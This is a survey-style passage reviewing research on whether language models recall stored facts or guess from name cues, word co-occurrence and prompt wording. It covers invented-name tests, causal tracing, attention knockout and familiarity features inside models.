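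*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, Smith and colleagues, 2025) examined two OLMo models and GPT-J. For each relation, it measured how well a single linear formula could imitate the model's step from subject to object. This measure had a correlation of 0.82 with how often the subjects and objects appeared together, compared with 0.66 for subject frequency alone. So the pairing seems to matter, beyond how familiar the model is with the subject. But the paper also uses co-occurrence as a stand-in for statements of the fact, citing earlier work that found the approximation quite accurate. Even if it is accurate on average, it fails in cases like Obama and Chicago, which are the cases that could distinguish recall from guessing.

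What we need are questions to which a model that recalls facts and a model that chooses the most frequent companion would give different answers:

| Question | Most frequent companion | Answer from recall | Answer from co-occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safari is a product of ____ | Apple | Apple | Apple |
| Safari was sold to ____ | Apple | Not Apple | Apple |
| Barack Obama was born in ____ | Chicago | Honolulu | Chicago |

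Most LAMA questions are probably like the first one, since Kang and Choi's rule got about 60% of them right. Elazar and colleagues' anti-patterns are like the second. They also ran their method on two imaginary models. One always gives the correct answer from the knowledge base, and its subject–object effect was 0.23 points. The other always chooses the object that appears most often with the subject, and its effect was 100 points. This is good evidence that correct recall alone would not produce the 18.5 points they found for BERT-base, although name cues and overlooked negations could have contributed.

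Kang and Choi's analysis of mistakes relies on questions like the third. It shows that when GPT-J is wrong, it often gives a word that frequently appears with the subject of the question. But the analysis can't rule out prompt bias, and it doesn't show how many of the right answers came from co-occurrence. Li and colleagues changed only the input, so their results show which words in it the model uses, not which training passages the model learned the answer from. The correlations reported by Liu and colleagues and by Merullo and colleagues can't separate recall from co-occurrence at all.

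### Writing the training text to order

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the training text themselves. In *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, Zhang, Li and Wu (2024) invented 20 pairs of facts about countries, their capitals and the animals the capitals are famous for. For example, Copperton is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. They trained existing models further on one of two versions of these facts.

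The narrative version states each fact directly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton." The referencing version never puts the answer in the sentence that states the relation. In the paper's illustration with real cities, a passage might say that London is coloured red, Paris green and Rome blue, and that the capital of France is coloured green. All three cities appear with France in the passage, so a model has to use the colour to work out which is the capital.

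Zhang and colleagues used two ratios to test what the models had learned:

Comparison ratio = P("Paris" | "The capital city of France is") / P("London" | "The capital city of France is")

Negation ratio = P("Paris" | "The capital city of France is") / P("Paris" | "The capital city of France is not")

If a model has learned the fact, its comparison ratio and negation ratio should both be high. If it has only learned that the words go together, the comparison ratio should still be high, but the negation ratio should be close to 1, because adding "not" doesn't change which other words are present. Models trained on the narrative text showed this second pattern, while those trained on the referencing text had both ratios well above 1.

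The models then answered questions that used the facts in different ways:

| Question | LLaMA 3 8B, narrative | LLaMA 3 8B, referencing | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| The same, as multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% | 53.1% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% | 49.9% | 92.5% |
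| Which of two cities' animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
| Which animal is Andoria's capital famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

The direct question in the first row, the kind used in knowledge probes, hardly distinguishes the two versions. The differences appear when the model has to reverse a fact, combine two facts or use one in a comparison. A larger model didn't solve the problem. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA 3 answered only 35.0% of the two-step questions correctly after narrative training, compared with 91.2% after referencing training.

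Zhang and colleagues conclude that narrative text mostly teaches co-occurrence, while referencing text teaches what they call true factual association. The experiment is strong evidence that the form of the training text affects what a model can do with a fact, but weaker evidence that the narrative models learned only co-occurrence. A model might store that Copperton is famous for its lion in a form that only a direct question can retrieve. It would then fail the other tasks, even though its answer to the direct question would be exact recall. The negation ratio has the same problem as the anti-patterns with "not". The referencing text may also not remove co-occurrence completely. If the wrong cities vary from passage to passage, the right one will still appear with the country most often overall.

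Referencing text also helped with real facts. Zhang and colleagues trained LLaMA 3 8B on facts that had recently been added to Wikipedia. On questions that combine several facts, training on ordinary statements raised its accuracy from 27.4% to 61.3%, and training on referencing text raised it to 74.6%. Accuracy on direct questions was again almost the same, at about 98% in both cases.

Their other method, active forgetting, works with ordinary narrative text. They found that the model's answers to direct questions after narrative training depended mainly on changes in its middle layers, while the tasks that required reasoning depended on the lowest third. They therefore proceeded as follows:

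1. Train the whole model on the narrative text.
2. Reset the upper two thirds of its layers to their values before this training.
3. Train the whole model on the same text again.

Resetting the upper layers raised LLaMA 3 8B's accuracy from 38.8% to 51.2% on the two-step questions about invented cities, and from 61.3% to 66.2% on the questions combining real facts. Training only the lowest third of the layers from the start gave 40.5% and 59.6%, so the reset itself seems to matter. Zhang and colleagues argue that the model learns co-occurrence quickly, and its predictions become so good that little error is left to learn from. In their account, the reset brings the error back, so the lower layers continue to learn.

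These experiments concern facts added to an already trained model, and Zhang and colleagues note that learning during the original training may work differently. They suggest that models learn common facts well then because those facts appear in many variations. If so, co-occurrence should be a greater problem for facts that appear in only a few, similarly worded texts.

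## Tests with invented names and the evidence on current models

Zhang, Li and Wu invented countries so that they could control the information about them in a model's training text. Leaving the training text alone and inventing only the name in the question takes less work. If no text mentions a Torvald Ekmark, a model that gives his birthplace as Sweden can't be recalling that from its training text.

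A pattern across many names is stronger evidence than one such answer, since a model that has to fill a blank will always produce something. If Swedish-sounding names lead to "Sweden" and Portuguese-sounding ones to "Portugal", the model is using name cues. If every name leads to "the United States", prompt bias is the better explanation. Co-occurrence between subject and answer can't explain either pattern, because the full name has never appeared next to any answer.

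Saynova and colleagues used this method to show that GPT-2 XL guesses about invented people. Working out how often a model guesses about real people is harder. Suppose a model answers "Sweden" for 90 of 100 real people with Swedish names who were born in Sweden, and for 70 of 100 invented people with Swedish names. Something other than the type of name must explain at least 20 of the 90 right answers. The other 70 weren't necessarily guesses, because a model can remember a fact that it could also have guessed.

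To get a single estimate, we need an assumption. If the people whose birthplaces the model remembers are no easier to guess than the rest, and it guesses whenever it doesn't remember, the share r that it remembers satisfies

0.90 = r + (1 − r) × 0.70,

which gives r = 0.67. Without the assumption, r could be anything from 0.20 to 0.90. Invented names therefore measure guessing directly only for people about whom the model has stored nothing.

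### Making a name that nobody has

For *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, researchers asked ChatGPT-5.2 for candidate names and looked up each one with Infini-gram, a tool that counts how often a sequence of words occurs in very large text collections. They kept only the names that occurred in none of those collections.

Wang and Song matched each invented name to a celebrity's region and gender. They rejected any name that belonged to someone whose Wikidata entry linked to at least ten pages on Wikipedia and its sister sites.

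Both checks can miss real namesakes. A name that sounds natural probably belongs to somebody, and the name of a person whose Wikidata entry is linked to only nine pages would have passed Wang and Song's check. Infini-gram is stricter, but it searches public collections, and the developers of most large models don't publish their training text. An exact search also misses other spellings of a name.

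A name can be absent from every collection and still have familiar parts. "Torvald" suggests Scandinavia whether or not anyone is called Torvald Ekmark. This is useful to a researcher who wants to measure the effect of name cues, but a problem for one who wants a neutral name. A more unusual name is less likely to belong to a real person and gives a weaker cue. However, a model may treat a very unusual name differently from a real one, so the test could understate how much the model guesses about real people.

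### Invented names for bystanders

The study of contextually mediated recall tested whether a model can still recall a fact when a short story introduces the subject. For example, a prompt might describe an invented person who travels to a country on business and has to fill in government forms, then ask which language to use, rather than ask directly for the country's official language. It covered 1,742 facts in five languages and nine models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters.

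The stories generally lowered accuracy, but the names in them made little difference. When the researchers replaced the invented names in the English prompts with common English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean or Chinese ones, no model's accuracy varied by more than 1.1 percentage points between the five origins. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, stayed between 79.3% and 80.0%. Within each language, real names did not consistently raise or lower accuracy compared with invented ones.

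These models may still use name cues. The invented name belongs to the traveller, while the fact concerns the country. The experiment shows that a bystander's name hardly affects the model's answers, but it doesn't test cues in the subject's own name.

Those cues are still present in the questions about native languages. In the story version, the traveller finds a letter that the subject wrote as a child, and the prompt gives the subject's real name. On the direct version in English, even the smallest models got most of the 130 answers right, with Llama 3.2 1B scoring 93.8% and Gemma 3 1B 90.0%. They may have stored the native languages of well-known people, or they may have guessed from the names, since BERT gained most from names on this kind of question. Asking for the native languages of invented people would have helped to separate the two explanations.

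### Names that models claim to recognise

Wang and Song first showed three commercial models each name on its own, asked whether they knew a particular person by that name, and told them not to guess. Some of the names were wholly invented. Others shared a first name or surname with the celebrity, or differed from the celebrity's name by a single character.

| Name shown | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
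|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity's own name, recognised | 92.7% | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Same first name, recognised | 4.0% | 18.5% | 13.8% |
| Same surname, recognised | 3.3% | 11.0% | 9.3% |
| Invented name, recognised | 5.1% | 19.9% | 14.5% |
| Near miss, linked to the celebrity | 66.0% | 95.3% | 79.2% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash claimed to know one invented name in five, and GPT-5.6 Luna one in seven. A model's claim to recognise someone is therefore weak evidence that it has stored anything about them. Some of the claims may be correct, because the check against Wikidata did not rule out less famous people with the same names. Confusion with the matched celebrity is unlikely to be the main cause, since the models claimed to know fewer of the names that shared a part with the celebrity's name than of those that shared no part.

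An invented name that is one character away from a famous one carries a different risk. A model will usually connect it with the famous person, and its answers may then come from stored facts about that person.

GPT-5.6 Luna sometimes supplied a celebrity's real occupation when the text didn't mention one, but it never gave that occupation when an invented name appeared in the same text. Nor did it do so for names that shared only a first name or surname with the celebrity, and near misses produced the celebrity's details in only about 1% of cases. These results suggest that the model wasn't just labelling people as entertainers, a habit that would often give the right answer in a sample full of actors and musicians.

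The control was also zero for country. The invented names came from the celebrities' own regions, so a model that inferred countries from names should sometimes have given the matching one. However, Wang and Song had told the models to use only the text and let them answer "cannot determine". Knowledge probes usually require an answer, so this zero doesn't show what the same models would do in a probe.

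All three models did guess gender from names, although the texts gave no indication of it. Claude Sonnet 5.5 assigned a gender to about 17% of the invented names and Gemini 3.8 Flash to about 10%. GPT-5.6 Luna did so for about a third of all names, real and invented, and for half when the prompt warned that annotators with low accuracy would lose their place in the project.

### Whether missed facts are absent or out of reach

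If a current model has stored nearly every fact people ask about, it rarely needs to guess. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured storage and recall separately in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, researchers showed it the opening of a Wikipedia article, cut off just before the answer. In one task the model continued the text, and in the other it answered a question added to the text. It had eight attempts at each task. The researchers counted the fact as stored if more than half of the model's gradable answers were right on at least one task.

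To test recall, they asked the model four short questions without the article. Two asked for the original answer, and two gave that answer and asked for the subject. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four. They repeated the test with thinking, where the model writes intermediate steps before it answers.

| Share of facts | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Gemma 3 27B | Gemma 3 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
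| Stored | 98.1% | 95.3% | 76.4% | 14.3% |
| Stored and recalled without thinking | 72.2% | 61.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |
| Stored and recalled only with thinking | 14.9% | 21.5% | 8.6% | 0.5% |
| Stored but not recalled | 10.9% | 12.2% | 31.6% | 13.0% |

By this measure, the strongest models have stored most of the facts they miss. Gemini 3 Pro failed on about an eighth of the facts even with thinking, but only 1.9% of the facts were missing from storage. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall is now the main obstacle for such models.

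The storage test doesn't rule out guesses based on names. The article openings average 116 words and contain real names, places and dates, any of which could suggest the answer. Calderon and colleagues turned thinking off during this test to prevent inference and educated guesses, but a model can guess from a name without thinking. BERT output "Italian" for Daniel Ceccaldi without any intermediate steps.

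The study's main safeguard was to have Gemini 2.5 Pro select answers that a reader couldn't guess from the preceding text. In one example, the text names three founders of the Scottish band Love and Money and breaks off before the name of the fourth, the bassist Bobby Paterson. Nobody could infer that name from the other three. But relying on a language model to identify unguessable answers is a weaker safeguard than a control with invented names.

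Because of this gap, a fact that a model never stored may count as stored but not recalled. The model may guess the fact from clues in a long passage, then fail on a short question that lacks them. Gemini 3 Pro's results on rare facts fit this pattern. On the least visited fifth of pages, 94.5% of facts were counted as stored, and the model recalled 63.3% of those without thinking. On the most visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that rare facts are harder to retrieve, but clues in the passages could account for part of the difference.

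Gemma 3 1B completed only 14.3% of the passages, which suggests that such clues aren't the whole explanation. If the passages gave many answers away, even a small model should have scored higher. In the other study, a Gemma model of the same size got 90.0% of the native languages right. Those questions may concern better-known subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the facts Calderon and colleagues chose are much harder to guess. A larger model may still make better use of faint clues. Researchers could test this by putting invented names into the passages and counting how often each model still gives the original answer.

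The recall test is harder to pass by guessing because it asks about each fact in both directions. A model that can infer "French" from the name "Jean" still can't infer "Jean Marais" from "French". Some reversed questions add a detail to make the answer unique. One asks which film directed by Paola Cortellesi premiered at a particular festival, and a model that links her name with the film's title could answer it without knowing about the premiere. Even so, Gemini 3 Pro's 72.2% is good evidence that it recalls a large majority of these facts.

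### Counting the passages that mention both

Another way to look for guesses is to check the text a model was trained on. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, trained 12 models with up to 1 billion parameters on English Wikipedia and built an index of every passage that mentions a given entity. They identified mentions using hyperlinks, a program that links names to entities, and another that links words such as "he" and "the team" to what they refer to.

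A search for "Buffalo Bills" would miss a passage that calls the football team "Buffalo", while a search for "Buffalo" would also find passages about the city. Over 97% of the passages the index returned were about the right entity, even in long lists of results, compared with 84% and 27% for two methods that search for names as text. An index like this would make the deletion test more practical, since the test requires removing every passage about a person.

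Gottesman and colleagues tested the models on PopQA, a set of questions about both popular and obscure subjects. The 1-billion-parameter model got 7.4% right overall, but 66% on questions whose subject and answer often appeared together. Accuracy correlated more closely with the number of passages containing both than with the number about either one alone or the number of visits to their Wikipedia pages. This agrees with Kang and Choi's results, and the counts are more reliable because they include indirect mentions.

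Within this range of sizes, larger models did better than smaller ones when the subject and answer appeared together in at least 100 passages, but hardly better when they appeared together in fewer, but at least one. For these rarer facts, guessing would have helped the larger models nearly as much as the smaller ones.

Questions whose subject and answer never appear in the same training passage would be the most informative, because a model could answer them correctly only by guessing or by combining several passages. Even the rarest facts that Gottesman and colleagues discuss have a subject and answer that appear together in at least one passage, so their results don't give a guessing rate. But the training text, the models and the index are all public, so other researchers could measure it.

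Guesses may also affect the results on learning and forgetting. A fact counted as learned once the model answered at least one question about it correctly, and as forgotten if the model later failed. The model forgot even some facts with more than 1,000 shared passages. It may have lost them, but a guess that changed during training would look the same.

### A model trained without names

In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) removed all names from the training text. A program replaced each name with a label giving its type and a number, such as "person 184". The labels were consistent only within a document, so "person 184" in one article had no connection with "person 184" in another. Dates and other numbers stayed in the text.

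They trained models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters on this text, and standard models of the same design on the original version. They made the same replacements in questions before giving them to the model. A model trained on the altered text can't learn where Astrid Lindgren was born, and when someone asks about her, it can't use her Swedish name as a clue.

Without a supporting text, the models' accuracy was close to random, even though the program missed 10% to 13% of the names and so allowed some leakage. The models could still use facts they were given. When the researchers supplied the relevant information with the LAMA questions, a model with 1.7 billion parameters scored 48.5%, compared with 43.2% for its standard counterpart, after both had received further training on the task.

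The near-random score shows that closed-book answers depend on names in the training text, but it doesn't show how much they depend on facts and how much on cues. The replacement also removes place names, so the model never learns "Sweden" as a possible answer. A researcher could separate facts from cues by training two other models. In the first model's training text, each person would have one new name throughout, chosen without regard to nationality. This would preserve the facts but make the names uninformative. In the second model's training text, each person would have a different name in every document, always from their own country. This would preserve the cues but make it very hard to connect facts about the same person.

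Cohen and colleagues did train comparison models on text with shuffled entities, but they were testing whether any disruption of the text would improve reading as much as removing names did.

### How far guessing shrinks with scale

A larger model stores more facts, so it guesses less often. It also learns more about names and countries, so its guesses get better. A higher score on questions about birthplaces or native languages could come from either change.

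Ages are more useful here, because a person's age is hard to guess from their name. In Wang and Song's recognition test, the three commercial models chose the right age group out of five for 97.1% to 99.2% of the celebrities they recognised. BERT-large got only 1.4% of birth dates right. An age group is much easier to get right than an exact date, and these celebrities' pages are among the most visited on English Wikipedia. But guessing from names could not be right 97% of the time, so current commercial models clearly recall facts about very famous people of a kind that BERT mostly failed to supply.

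Much less is certain about obscure people, where a model has the most reason to guess. None of the five studies estimates what share of a current model's right answers are guesses. They repeat some of the findings on older models, but not others:

| Finding on older models | Result in the five studies |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL guesses facts about invented people | Repeated for gender in three current commercial models, but not tested for birthplace or native language in an ordinary probe |
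| BERT does worse when the subject's name is less helpful | Not repeated |
| The wording alone makes some answers more likely | Not repeated |
| Accuracy rises with co-occurrence | Repeated with better counts, on models much smaller than today's leading ones |
| BERT-large knows almost no birth dates | Changed for celebrities, whose age groups current models nearly always get right |

Researchers could test current models directly with fairly little effort. They would ask the models for the birthplaces and native languages of invented people, require an answer, and compare the results with those for real people whose names come from the same countries.

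## What happens inside a model when it recalls and when it guesses

Tests with invented names show what a model answers when it has nothing to recall, but not whether it uses different internal processes to guess and to recall. If it does, researchers could in principle distinguish a guess from a recalled answer by examining the model's internal computation, even for someone like Jean Marais, whose name alone suggests the right answer.

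Saynova and colleagues tried this with causal tracing and attention knockout, two methods that other researchers had developed to study recall. Both interfere with the model's computation while it processes a question.

### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 XL, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer. It splits a question such as "The Space Needle is in the city of" into tokens and represents each token by a list of numbers, its hidden state. The name takes up four tokens: "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". A stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL, then updates the hidden states one after another. Each layer has two parts, or sublayers:

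- Attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. For example, it can add information about "Space" to the state at "le".
- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small network that transforms the state at each token using only that state.

The layer adds the output of both parts to what was there before:

new state = old state + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model calculates the probabilities for the next word from the state at the prompt's final token, "of". Information moves only from left to right, so the whole name is first available at its last token, "le". To answer "Seattle", the model has to move information about the Space Needle from the name to the prompt's final token, and only attention can do this.

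### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find out which hidden states matter for a factual answer. It works as follows:

1. Run the question normally and save all the hidden states.
2. Run it again, but add random noise to the subject's tokens before the first layer, so that the model loses information about the subject.
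3. Repeat the noisy run, replacing one hidden state with the saved one, and see how far the probability of the original answer recovers. Do this for every token and layer in turn.

In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), the noise lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%. The total effect is the difference, 92.2 percentage points. If restoring one state raised the probability to 40.1% (an invented number), its indirect effect would be 40 percentage points. To measure the MLPs, researchers usually restore several neighbouring layers together, ten in this example, so the method locates the important layers only roughly.

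Meng and colleagues averaged the effects over 1,000 factual statements for GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring a single state, at the last token of the subject in layer 15, recovered 8.7 of them. At that token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues also restored states while keeping the MLP outputs for the last token of the subject's name at their noisy values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then had little effect, so these states must normally act through the MLPs. Keeping attention at its noisy values instead made no such difference. They concluded that the MLPs in the middle layers recall stored properties of the subject when the model processes the last token of its name, and that attention later copies the result to the end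 of the question.

### Attention knockout

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, asked how the information gets to the final token. They used a method called attention knockout, which stops the final token from receiving information directly from chosen words across neighbouring layers, nine at a time in GPT-2 XL. They then measured how much the probability of the answer fell.

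Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability by up to 60%, while blocking the other words, which express the relation, in earlier layers reduced it by 35% to 45%. Geva and colleagues describe recall in three steps. First, the early MLPs fill the state at the last subject token with words associated with the subject. Then the relation reaches the final token, and finally attention extracts the matching attribute from the subject's state.

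The evidence for the first step doesn't distinguish facts from associations. Geva and colleagues converted the subject's state into words and checked how many of the top 50 appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose to nearly half in the later layers, but a word can appear in a paragraph about someone without naming one of their attributes. The top words for Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta", but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

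### The questions behind the earlier findings

Both studies used questions that the model answered correctly and treated those answers as recall. For GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues took 1,209 such questions from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset. Saynova and colleagues say the causal tracing result was based on the same 1,209, but Meng and colleagues report 1,000 statements.

They checked these questions for signs of guessing, using filters adapted from the work on names and question wording. The filters flagged 510 questions. The wording alone favoured the answer in 335, the name alone in 155, and both in 20. For example, GPT-2 XL correctly gave Italy as the country of citizenship of Giuseppe Angeli, whose name is plainly Italian.

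Saynova and colleagues also used the number of visits to a subject's Wikipedia page in 2019 to estimate whether the model had memorised facts about it. In 365 cases the subject scored below 1,000, which they consider too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact. The filters had already flagged 172 of these, so 703 of the 1,209 questions, or 58%, had at least one of the two warning signs. Only 478 had a popular subject and no flag. (The remaining 28 have no popularity score.)

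As with LAMA-UHN, a warning sign doesn't prove that the model guessed. But some questions were clearly unsuitable for studying recall. In 22 cases, adding noise to the subject made the original answer more likely, and the filters had flagged 18 of those for their wording. Eight questions contained the word "not" and still counted as correct when the model gave the usual answer. One of them said that a medical association's expertise is not in the field of "medicine".

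### Four kinds of prediction

Saynova and colleagues therefore built new datasets, called PrISM, for GPT-2 XL and for Llama 2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters. Each model needs its own dataset because models differ in what they have stored and in which answers they favour. Three criteria sort the predictions:

1. Does the question call for a fact, and is the prediction the right type of answer, such as a place for a birthplace?
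2. Does the model keep giving this answer when the question is reworded?
3. Is there a reason to think that the answer came from memory and not from a clue in the name or wording?

A prediction must meet all three criteria to count as exact recall. One that fails the first is generic language modelling, one that fails only the second is guesswork, and one that fails only the third is heuristics recall, which corresponds to an educated guess.

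| Scenario | Subject | Conditions | Example for GPT-2 XL | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic language modelling | Any Wikipedia subject | The original text doesn't continue with a number or capitalised word | "Nara also enjoyed success in" → "the" | 1,000 |
| Guesswork | Real, but obscure | The answer is in the top three for only one wording | "Joseph Clay was originally from" → "Ohio" | 3,282 |
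| Heuristics recall | Invented | The answer is in the top three for at least five wordings, and one kind of clue explains it | "Serok Nuvrome, a citizen of" → "Ukraine" | 8,352 |
| Exact recall | Real and popular | The answer is in the top three for at least five wordings, is correct, and no filter flags it | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of" → "Singapore" | 1,322 |

The three scenarios that involve facts cover seven relations, including birthplace, citizenship and field of work. Guesswork answers can be incorrect, as "Ohio" is, since Clay came from Philadelphia. The invented subjects came from an online name generator, and the researchers removed any whose exact name was in Wikidata.

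There are fewer facts than samples, because each wording of a fact counts as a separate sample. The 1,322 exact recall samples for GPT-2 XL come from only 191 facts. Each of the two Llama 2 models has between 5,000 and 6,000 samples from about 600 facts.

### What the interventions showed

Saynova and colleagues first ran causal tracing on 1,000 samples from each scenario, choosing those with high answer probabilities. They divided each recovery by the total effect so that questions the model answered very confidently wouldn't count more than the others.

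Only exact recall produced a clear peak in the middle-layer MLPs at the last subject token. For guesswork and generic language modelling, late-layer states at the final token mattered most. For heuristics, no position stood out, though the last subject token mattered more than it did in generic language modelling. The results for Llama 2 were similar. Restricting the sample to likely cases of recall made the peak clearer, which supports Meng and colleagues' view that these MLPs have a role in recall.

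Averaging can also hide the difference between recall and guessing. When Saynova and colleagues mixed 330 exact recall samples with 340 heuristics samples and 330 guesswork samples, the average still showed the middle-layer peak. To illustrate with invented percentages, suppose restoring the middle-layer MLPs recovers 30% of the lost probability in exact recall and 3% in the other cases. The average for the mixture is then 0.33 × 30% + 0.67 × 3%, or about 12%. If no other position recovers more than 5%, the middle layers still stand out, although two thirds of the samples barely use them. So the peak in the earlier studies doesn't show that most of their questions involved recall.

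Attention knockout also gave different results for the four scenarios. The table shows the largest fall in the probability of GPT-2 XL's answer, with Geva and colleagues' results for comparison.

| Questions | Subject blocked | Other words blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues' sample | 60% | 35–45% |
| Exact recall | 80% | 15–45% |
| Guesswork | 40% | 50% |
| Heuristics recall | No such fall | 20% |
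| Generic language modelling | 7% | 50% |

Saynova and colleagues think the earlier sample mixed exact recall with guesswork, which would explain why its 60% figure falls between 80% and 40%. They suggest that when the model uses heuristics, it has nothing stored about the subject for attention to extract, and the late MLPs at the final token produce the answer.

This can't be the whole explanation for guesses based on names. If GPT-2 XL answers "Japan" for the invented Hirashima Hideyoshi because the name sounds Japanese, information about the name must reach the final token. Looking at the two main kinds of clue separately helps a little. Blocking the subject slightly lowered the probability of answers based on names but raised that of answers based on the wording, so the combined result hides opposite effects.

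Information about the name may also have reached the final token by another route, so the small effect of the knockout doesn't show that these guesses are independent of the name. Each knockout covers only nine of the 48 layers, and the final token could receive the information in the other layers. It could also receive it indirectly, from the state at a later word such as "citizenship".

### Identifying the scenario from the inside

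To test whether the internal patterns are distinct enough to identify the scenario, Saynova and colleagues trained a small neural network on the causal tracing results for the first and last tokens of the subject and the final token of the question. Its accuracy was 0.72 to 0.78 for the three models, compared with 0.25 for random choice.

The table shows how it classified 250 test samples of each kind for GPT-2 XL.

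| True scenario | Classified as exact recall | Heuristics | Guesswork | Generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact recall | 180 | 52 | 15 | 3 |
| Heuristics recall | 28 | 184 | 29 | 9 |
| Guesswork | 15 | 51 | 138 | 46 |
| Generic language modelling | 2 | 11 | 10 | 227 |

Generic language modelling was the easiest to identify but the least interesting here, because "the" is obviously not a factual answer. On the other three scenarios, the network was right 67% of the time, which is well above chance but not reliable enough to settle how a model arrived at a particular answer. It classified about one in five exact recall samples as heuristics.

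Even these numbers may be too high. The 1,000 exact recall samples used for training and testing came from at most 191 facts, so different wordings of the same fact probably appeared in both sets. The network might then have learned to recognise the tracing patterns of particular names. To rule this out, researchers would have to test it only on subjects absent from its training data.

### Recall or familiarity

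A more serious difficulty is that the scenarios use different kinds of subjects. Exact recall uses popular real subjects, guesswork uses obscure real ones, and heuristics uses invented ones. Blocking the subject lowered the probability of the answer by 80% for exact recall, 40% for guesswork and not at all for heuristics. The names probably become less familiar in the same order, so the model might be processing familiar names differently, whether or not it has stored the fact being asked about.

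The scenarios also differ in whether their answers are correct. All exact recall answers are correct, while guesswork answers may be wrong and answers about invented subjects can't be right or wrong. When Saynova and colleagues repeated causal tracing on low-probability samples, the final token became more important. They acknowledge that this could be a fault in their test of confidence or a real difference between high- and low-probability answers.

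They also say their filters don't catch every guess, and some of their own examples of exact recall contain possible clues. Ong is a common surname in Singapore, so "Singapore" is a reasonable guess for Thomas Ong. GPT-2 XL also correctly gave Japan as the country of origin of the music genre Shibuya-kei. The genre's name sounds Japanese, but the name filter missed it because it covers only people. Still, both subjects are popular enough that the model may well have stored the facts.

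Such a leak would probably make the difference between recall and guessing look smaller than it is, because some guesses would be counted as recall. The difference in familiarity is a more serious problem for the interpretation, because it could produce the whole contrast even if recall and guessing did not differ.

### Signals for a known name

There is direct evidence that models have internal signals for familiar names. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for these signals in Gemma 2 with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into a few patterns from a very large set. They asked the model about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong.

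Some patterns were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. The same patterns distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of entity. For example, one was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelt "Michael Joordan". The patterns were clearest in the middle layers, from around layer 9 in the 2-billion-parameter model. Ferrando and colleagues found similar patterns in Llama 3.1 8B.

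These patterns influence what the model does. When the researchers strengthened the one for unknown names, the chat version of the smaller model refused nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a well-known basketball player. When they strengthened the pattern for known names, the model made up details about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown.

The patterns also affect certain attention components that move attributes from the subject to the final token. In Gemma 2, these components gave more weight to known names than to unknown ones, and strengthening the pattern for unknown names reduced this weight even for a known name. If GPT-2 XL works similarly, familiarity alone could explain the knockout results, in which blocking the subject has a large effect for popular subjects and hardly any for invented ones.

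Ferrando and colleagues defined known entities by the model's right answers, so it isn't clear how far familiarity differs from stored facts in this experiment. They acknowledge that the model could have guessed some of those answers. A better way to identify familiar names would exclude guesses, as *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) does. It asks 36 recent models what they know about a person, giving a short description such as the person's job. A model gets credit only for a correct, specific fact that nobody could guess or derive from the description.

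Even a name that passes this test can lead to a wrong answer. The forum post *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b* reports that, in Arabic, Gemma 2 confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai. Strengthening or weakening the familiarity signals also affected this wrong answer, so the signals can be active when the model is familiar with the subject but gets the fact wrong.

The post also summarises Anthropic's research on its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, which refuses to answer by default unless signals for known entities suppress the refusal. This mechanism could lead to guesses about familiar people in particular, because recognising a name may suppress the refusal even when the model hasn't stored the requested fact. Recognition is also unreliable in current models, which sometimes claimed to know the invented names that Wang and Song showed them.

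### Reading an answer from the subject's state

If familiarity says little about a particular fact, it might help to check whether the answer itself is present in the hidden state at the last subject token. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested how easily it can be read from there. For each relation, they looked for a matrix W and a vector b such that

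answer state ≈ W × subject state + b.

Hernandez and colleagues tested whether a linear formula, W × subject state + b, could approximate the answer state. The subject state comes from an intermediate layer, and the model calculates its next word from the answer state. They derived W and b from the model's own behaviour on eight examples of a relation, then checked whether the formula predicted the same word as the full model for new subjects. In GPT-J, it did so more than 60% of the time for almost half of the 47 relations tested. For the chief executives of companies, no method of this kind got above 6%, although GPT-J named many of them correctly.

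They also used the formula in reverse. They calculated how to change the state for "Miles Davis" so that the formula would give "guitar" instead of "trumpet". After they made that change, GPT-J continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar". So for relations where the formula works well, the model can use the information that the formula extracts from the subject's state.

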